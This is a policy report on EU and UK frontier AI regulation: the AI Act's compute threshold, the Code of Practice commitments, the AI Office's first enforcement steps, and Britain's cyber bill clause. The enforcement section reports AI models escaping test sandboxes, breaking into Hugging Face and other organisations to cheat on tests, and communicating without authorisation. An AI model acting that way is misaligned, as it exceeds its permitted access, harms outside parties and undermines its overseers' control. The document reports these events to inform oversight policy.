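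The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but defends it because it is easy to estimate and combines the size of the model and of the training data in one number. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also supports compute for now but favours having the option of a test based on capabilities. It acknowledges that such a test would leave companies uncertain of their legal position, because models soon reach the top scores on any given benchmark, new benchmarks replace it, and there is no standard way of running them.

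The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, such as DeepSeek-V3, as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of weights, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give new reasons.

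Designation formally extends the extra rules to models below the threshold, but it comes late. Providers must assess the risks of a model above the threshold before release, while they have no extra obligations for a model below it until the Commission has noticed the model, studied it and told them of its decision. By then, thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model.

The Commission must also change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Changing the number would not solve both problems at once. Raising it would release outdated models such as Llama 3.1 but also let more efficient ones through, while lowering it would catch more efficient models but keep the outdated ones covered. Adding benchmarks to the test, which Article 51 also allows, is more promising.

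### What Article 55 requires

The provider of a model with systemic risk has all the duties of the lower tier, without the open-source exemption, and four more under Article 55:

- It evaluates the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and has people attack the model to find weaknesses.
- It assesses and reduces the systemic risks that could arise in the EU from the model's development, release or use.
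- It tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- It protects the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

The article takes up less than a page, and words such as "adequate" and "undue" don't specify how many tests are enough or when a risk is low enough to release the model. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice, which the AI Office helps industry and outside experts to draw up. Providers can rely on a code until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first code, but it came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

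### The ten commitments on safety and security

Two of the Code of Practice's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, explain how to comply with Article 53. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Yoshua Bengio, one of its authors, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

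Under Commitment 1, a company adopts a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories had promised. The framework describes levels of risk, called tiers, and the safeguards the company would need at each. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It reviews the framework, and any failures to follow it, at least every 12 months.

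Under Commitment 2, a company makes its own list of risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm, but the list must include four risks. METR names them in *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for companies that want to follow the code: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The Seoul ministers had named only two dangerous abilities.

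The company then analyses each risk under Commitment 3. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and runs evaluations. It also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word like "moderate". This is a significant concession, given how vague the companies' own frameworks have been.

The company must keep monitoring a model after release. It must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. AISI has often had to rely on companies' goodwill for this kind of access.

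Commitment 4 requires the company to decide whether to go ahead with a model. For each risk, the company must set measurable capability tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It adds a safety margin in case, for example, a test failed to bring out the model's full abilities. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall it.

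This is a stricter form of the Seoul promise to stop, and requiring measurable tiers addresses a real fault in the companies' own thresholds. Each company still chooses its tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable, but unlike under the Seoul promise, it must now justify its choice to a regulator.

Commitment 5 of the code covers safeguards. Examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring requests, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Safeguards must withstand attacks, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and must suit the way the company releases the model. Refusal training that works well in a closed chatbot may therefore not be enough for a model that anyone can download.

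Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access. The company states which attackers it is defending against, from criminals to its own employees, and protects the model's weights accordingly. The commitment ends once the company publishes the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. The second exception makes sense because a thief would gain nothing by stealing such a model.

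The most useful document for the AI Office is probably the model report in Commitment 7, which the company normally has to submit by the day of release. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation so officials can see what the model did as well as its score. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months unless little has changed.

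If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can release the model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. Under these rules, Google would have had to explain promptly to the AI Office why it was going ahead with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for owning its risks and for monitoring how they are managed. The board or a similar body has to oversee both and get independent assurance that the risk management system works. A company is sure to meet the main requirement if, among other things, it has a senior executive for risk who does not also run research or products. The European Commission was still working out how to interpret this commitment more than a year after the code came out, and its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a checklist.

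Commitment 9 puts deadlines on the Act's "without undue delay". They run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
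| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code stresses that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, since a company might look less hard for problems if it feared that reporting them would be treated as one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

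Under Commitment 10, the company keeps detailed records for at least ten years after release. It publishes summaries of its framework and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive parts. This is the code's weakest commitment for anyone outside the AI Office. Mistral signed the code but was slow to publish a full framework. It may have given one to the AI Office without the public knowing.

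Following all ten commitments does not guarantee that a company is complying with the law. The chapter says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a company fell short of Article 55.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one company that had signed only the safety chapter.

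| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the code and the Seoul commitments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI |
| Signed the code only | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, among others |

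Many of the 21 signatories are small firms that have probably never trained a model with close to 10^25 operations. The safety chapter is optional for them, so signing mainly affects their paperwork and copyright policy. Only eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed the whole code.

Meta is the best-known company not to have signed the code of practice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported its refusal in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

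Kaplan has a point about some of the details, since Article 55 does not mention giving outsiders a version of the model with its safeguards removed, or reporting plans for the next six months. But the article does require state-of-the-art evaluation and the reduction of risks, and a code that merely repeated those words would have left developers with more legal uncertainty. Meta also gains little freedom by refusing to sign, because it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are "alternative adequate means" under the Act, without a ready-made list of measures to cite.

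xAI's reasons were narrower. It supported the safety chapter but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and described the copyright chapter as overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. This is an unusual split, since in 2023 the fight was over the safety duties and nobody was proposing to exempt developers from copyright law.

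Some companies, including Google, signed despite similar objections. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said he was concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, and mentioned departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Its *General FAQ* on signing also said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

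That first year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Two days earlier, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. No Chinese developer has signed the code, though several release models that Europeans can download freely. If any of these models carry systemic risk, the AI Office will have to assess them without the reports that signatories have agreed to provide.

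## Enforcement of the EU rules since August 2026, and the pressure to loosen or tighten them

Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with their duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not compel them to answer questions or fine them until 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The AI Office's first big case is therefore about testing, which the Act covers much less clearly than the sale of a finished model.

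### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists by article:

- Article 91: it can demand the documents that the Act makes providers keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply.
- Article 92: it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require the provider to give access.
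- Article 93: it can tell a provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101: it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission usually has to start by requesting information. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, but it can do so to check compliance only if the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. These steps protect companies from arbitrary orders, but make it hard for the Commission to act within days of a dangerous release.

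*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information. The Commission does not first have to prove that the model is dangerous. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and a fine can follow if the company ignores that too.

The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 per cent of a larger company's turnover is more than €15 million. Losing access to the EU market would probably cost a large developer far more than the fine.

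Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The later deadline applies only to those models, so Google already has to comply for any model it has released since August 2025.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had left a secure test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's live systems. The break-in was a way of cheating on the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

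Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. On 26 August, OpenAI published a full report on its own incident. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), in that report OpenAI acknowledged four kinds of misbehaviour, including unauthorised communication. Huxiu adds that safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication during tests in May but let the training continue.

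Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly blame the company. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur (lead negotiator) for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He reportedly called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint points to a weakness in having providers assess their own risks and report their own incidents. If the AI Office waits for those reports, the companies largely decide what it learns and when.

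Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so it may not have broken the reporting rules. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company can publish a blog post first and still meet the deadline. Faster reporting would not have stopped the attack, so Benifei's case for firmer enforcement is strongest for checks before an incident, such as asking how a company isolates its models during tests.

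### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with that date. It reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give 29 August instead. Huxiu's article says Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that day, but she had already discussed them with Euractiv by then.

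More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety, which Euractiv and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describe. The Commission wanted to know:

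- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model
- whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

Some developers of advanced models received no request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. Mätzler described the approach before August as very cooperative. He found the new requests, titled "Simple request for information", less simple than their title suggests, and took them as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

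The Commission has not published a list of the recipients of its requests. Virkkunen said in an October interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Huxiu also names Google, but Virkkunen did not, and Google had not replied to Euractiv's inquiry. The requests to Chinese companies are especially useful because the AI Office gets no regular reports from those companies under the Code of Practice.

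The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has since grown. Both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk reports that the Commission asked for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

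On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By early December the Commission had not announced a finding or a fine against either company.

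### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He said its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

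An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison gives a reason to regulate such tests, but it does not show that the AI Act already regulates them. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this does not help the Commission, because that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory and nobody at OpenAI planned this one.

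Article 55 may give the Commission a better argument, because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI would also find it harder to rely on an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. Scannell's reading is more persuasive for a model that a company never intended to sell.

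Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching duties that already applied. Their lawyers could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct before that date, although it can fine either company for giving misleading answers since then.

Huxiu's article treats the exemption as a structural gap, because lawmakers wrote the Act for finished models while some of the most dangerous behaviour now appears in unreleased ones. It points out that developing a model is one of the activities that bring a company under an Illinois law. However, that law's main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

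### An evaluation unit of 36 people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. Virkkunen said in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Britain's AI Security Institute, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

If all 36 staff worked only on following up the August requests, there would be roughly one person for each company. They also have to read safety frameworks and model reports, handle incidents and prepare evaluations. A large developer can assign more lawyers and engineers to a single request than the AI Office can assign to reviewing the response. The unit can probably investigate two or three companies thoroughly at a time, and will have to accept much of what the others submit without checking it.

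The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and evaluation. It has also opened channels for public complaints, companies that build on other companies' models, and whistleblowers, such as engineers who know that a test has gone wrong and may reveal more than a formal report would.

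The Commission has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to issue alerts, which can lead the Commission to class a model as carrying systemic risk. An alert can also prompt a request for information or an evaluation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel gives the AI Office some protection against missing a model that its own staff have no time to study, although most panel members have other jobs.

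The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

### The campaign for delay and the AI Omnibus

While the Commission was building up this capacity, companies and governments were asking it to slow down. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates because of how they are used, such as to choose job applicants. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause a few weeks earlier. In November 2025 France and Germany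 asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules.

The companies' complaint about the high-risk rules was reasonable, because a company that wanted to comply might have had no standard to follow and no official to ask. The rules rely on technical standards to explain what a company must do, and both the standards and national governments were late. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would act as their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

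In September 2025, Virkkunen opposed a delay and said that the standards had to be ready and the national authorities in place (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). But two months later the Commission proposed a delay in an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. The Parliament and the Council adopted the law in 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
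|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
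| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The AI Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for systems inside products by a year, so job applicants and borrowers have to wait longer for protection. The Omnibus did not change the main rules for frontier models, including the compute threshold. The companies therefore won most of what they wanted on high-risk systems but nothing comparable on general-purpose models.

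There was good reason to treat general-purpose models differently. The Code of Practice already tells their providers how to comply, so they could not make the same complaint about missing instructions. They also answer to one regulator in Brussels rather than 27 sets of national authorities. The competitiveness argument is weaker for these models too, since few of the developers with expensive duties are European. Mistral is the obvious exception, which may explain why it signed both the companies' letter and the code.

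Pressure also comes from Washington, where Donald Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Virkkunen's response to American fears that regulation will harm innovation: good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. This is plausible for a bank or hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system, but it does not show that any particular rule is worth the burden it imposes.

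### The campaign for firmer enforcement

Since the summer's incidents, the Commission has faced more criticism for doing too little. Uuk reported in October that people in the EU, including an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, were attacking the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use its other powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers tell it, for example about the compute they used and their test results.

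Verification is the more important request, because the Commission cannot credibly threaten to withdraw a model if it lacks the staff to show what is wrong with it. It also concerns budgets and hiring more than new law. The signatories argue that their measures would benefit European companies. That makes sense for the many companies that buy frontier AI, or that depend on systems frontier AI could attack, as Hugging Face's EU customers do. It makes less sense for a European developer trying to catch up.

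*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen maintains the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She has also suggested that some developers' warnings about their own products could be marketing, but added that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act lets her enforce that view against a model on sale.

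If the EU's courts accept Scannell's reading, the Commission could not police models still in testing until the Parliament and the Council amended the Act. That would reopen the law soon after the AI Omnibus and give the companies that asked for a pause on the general-purpose rules in 2025 another chance to get one.

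## The UK frontier AI bill that was promised and shelved, and the cyber security clause that followed

Britain has no frontier AI law, so it could not have opened an inquiry like the Commission's into OpenAI and Anthropic. Labour promised a frontier AI bill in 2024, put it off twice and never introduced it in Parliament. In October 2026 ministers instead proposed adding a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect hospitals, power companies and other essential services from cyberattacks.

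### The white paper of 2023

In March 2023, eight months before the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government published a white paper (a policy statement) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in banks. The principles had no legal force, and the paper proposed no new law or regulator. Ministers argued that a statute drafted so early would burden businesses and soon be out of date.

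Like the first draft of the EU's AI Act, this approach suited specialised programs better than frontier models. The Financial Conduct Authority can tell a bank to stop relying on a model, but neither it nor any other British regulator has the authority to ask OpenAI whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

The government accepted part of this objection in February 2024. In its response to the consultation on the white paper, it said every country would eventually have to legislate on AI and outlined binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It wanted to understand the risks better before legislating, and Sunak called an election three months later.

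### Labour's short bill

Labour's manifesto promised binding rules without waiting, but the new government was soon more cautious. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it listed no AI bill for the session. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come within a year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

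The planned bill was short and dealt with large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers would have had to give their models to AISI for testing. In a Lords debate from the first half of 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government still described a narrow bill. It would leave alone whatever existing regulators could handle and would look at "artificial general intelligence and the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI". Ministers were therefore keeping the white paper's approach for everyday uses of AI and filling the gap it had left on frontier AI.

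A narrow bill would have spared Parliament from deciding how much risk is too much, and it would have added few costs for companies because AISI was already testing models by agreement. But a duty to submit a model for testing does not by itself let anyone stop its release. A company could have received an alarming result and released the model anyway, although it would have known that officials held the evidence.

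### Two delays and a change of government

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill until at least the summer, having hoped to publish it before Christmas. Officially, they were still refining their proposals. The newspaper's Labour sources said the government wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Two weeks earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, which made the sources' account easier to believe.

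The second delay came in June 2025, when the Guardian reported that Kyle had decided to wait for a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. The government had proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians and writers were furious, and the House of Lords had repeatedly held up a separate data bill to try to protect them. Kyle needed somewhere to address copyright, but including it in the AI bill delayed a fairly simple testing duty until a much harder dispute could be settled, even though AISI can test models without resolving that dispute.

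Public opposition does not seem to be why the bill was shelved. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published that spring, 88 per cent of respondents thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk of harm.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) records that the government carried the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill over into the new session. Unfinished bills normally lapse when a session ends, so the carry-over preserved the one measure to which ministers could later add AI rules.

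Press reports in September 2026 said the plan for a frontier AI bill had lapsed during Starmer's last months in office. By the time they appeared, Burnham had abolished the science and technology department, whose officials had drafted the bill. AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office, so ministers there could still have taken up the draft.

Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, gave a different reason for not legislating. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan told an audience at Labour's annual conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

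John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but training is lawful if the developer buys licences or uses its own material. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator but had to drop that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

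Labour's short bill was meant to regulate frontier models developed abroad, so the difficulty of developing such models in Britain was not a reason to drop it.

The government was under growing pressure by then. Breese describes reports of AI agents from American developers attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned because he believed AI companies were failing to act responsibly.

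### How AI came into the cyber bill

On 12 October Narayan sounded much more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Many of them had already promised this in Seoul, and his appeal added no legal force to that promise.

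In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) said the country could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He was considering changes to the cyber bill to address AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. Examples of these changes were reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that span several organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

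He also announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office expects that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

The cyber bill amends regulations from 2018 that already require certain organisations to secure their systems and report incidents. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* lists them: operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. The bill adds several more groups, which a minister described to the Lords in July 2026 in a debate carried by Westminster Brief:

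- data centres above a certain size
- "large load controllers", which manage big flows of electricity to and from smart appliances
- medium and large managed service providers, which run IT or cyber security for other organisations and so have deep access to their systems

Regulators will also be able to designate "critical suppliers", the companies on which essential services most depend, and impose security requirements on them. The government plans separate regulations on how essential services must manage the risks from their suppliers, for instance through contracts, security checks and plans for carrying on if a supplier fails.

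None of this mentioned AI, and some MPs and peers wanted to change that. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, published by the UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, to deal with emergencies in which an AI system at a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network.

By September, peers were calling for an AI "kill switch". *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that British firms would still depend too heavily on foreign technology. A kill switch also might not stop an attack, because a minister can order a data centre in Slough to switch off, but the same model will probably still be running in Virginia, and an attack can come from there.

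### What the October clause allows

The government tabled its own clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and to stop them from happening again. Ministers will set the details in secondary legislation (regulations made under powers in the act) after consulting industry. Another change in the package limits information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

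Smith (2026), who opposes the clause, gives a much broader account of it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. At most, she writes, officials could use it to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and penalise companies that refuse. AISI can do none of this today without a developer's consent.

The bill as ministers introduced it in November 2025 has penalties large enough to matter to a frontier developer. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3 per cent for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated companies when national security is at risk, with fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover for disobeying.

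#### Which companies it reaches

Smith points out that these powers would extend to AI companies anywhere in the world. The whole bill covers firms that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. But an American developer would not fall under it just by having British users. It would most likely be covered through the rule on critical suppliers. If an energy company came to depend on an AI model to run its network, the regulator could designate the model's developer as a critical supplier.

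Smith thinks the same could happen to a developer whose open-weight model the energy company had built on, but that seems less likely. Under the November 2025 version of the bill, a regulator can designate a company only if it supplies goods or services directly to the regulated organisation and relies on its own computer systems to do so. A failure in those systems must also be able to disrupt an essential service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. OpenAI could meet this test if it ran a model for an electricity network through its own service. DeepSeek would have a good argument that it did not, because it has no contract with a company that downloads R1 and runs nothing for that company. The energy company would remain responsible for its own systems, including the downloaded model.

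#### Which incidents count

The bill covers incidents that affect computer networks and the information on them. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a regulated organisation must send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber attacks, receives both. Data centres, managed service providers and digital services must then warn customers the incident has probably harmed.

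The new rules also cover significant incidents that compromise a system's security without yet disrupting the service. For example, if an AI agent broke into a water company's control system and left without interrupting the supply, the company could still have to report the break-in. Narayan's interest in near misses extends further, to cases such as an agent that tried to break in and failed. A regulator that hears about repeated failed attempts by the same model has reason to question its developer before one succeeds.

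Such reports depend on the victim noticing what happened and recognising that an AI system was involved. A hospital may know only that somebody used a stolen password. The developer can often see much more in its logs, which is a good reason to let officials question developers as well.

### What the clause leaves out

The October clause covers only part of what a frontier AI law normally would. A model that gives a user a workable recipe for a pathogen or manipulates voters may do terrible harm without compromising any computer network. The clause also does little about a company that sells chatbots to consumers but supplies no essential service, however capable its models are.

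| | Labour's short bill, as planned | Cyber bill with the October clause | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of the most powerful models | Essential services and their important suppliers, including some AI developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carry systemic risk |
| Main danger | Severe risks from frontier models | Cyber attacks and loss of control that threaten essential services | Systemic risks, including biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and manipulation |
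| Before a model's release | Developers submit it to AISI for testing | No general duty to submit it for testing | Provider assesses the risks of the most capable models |

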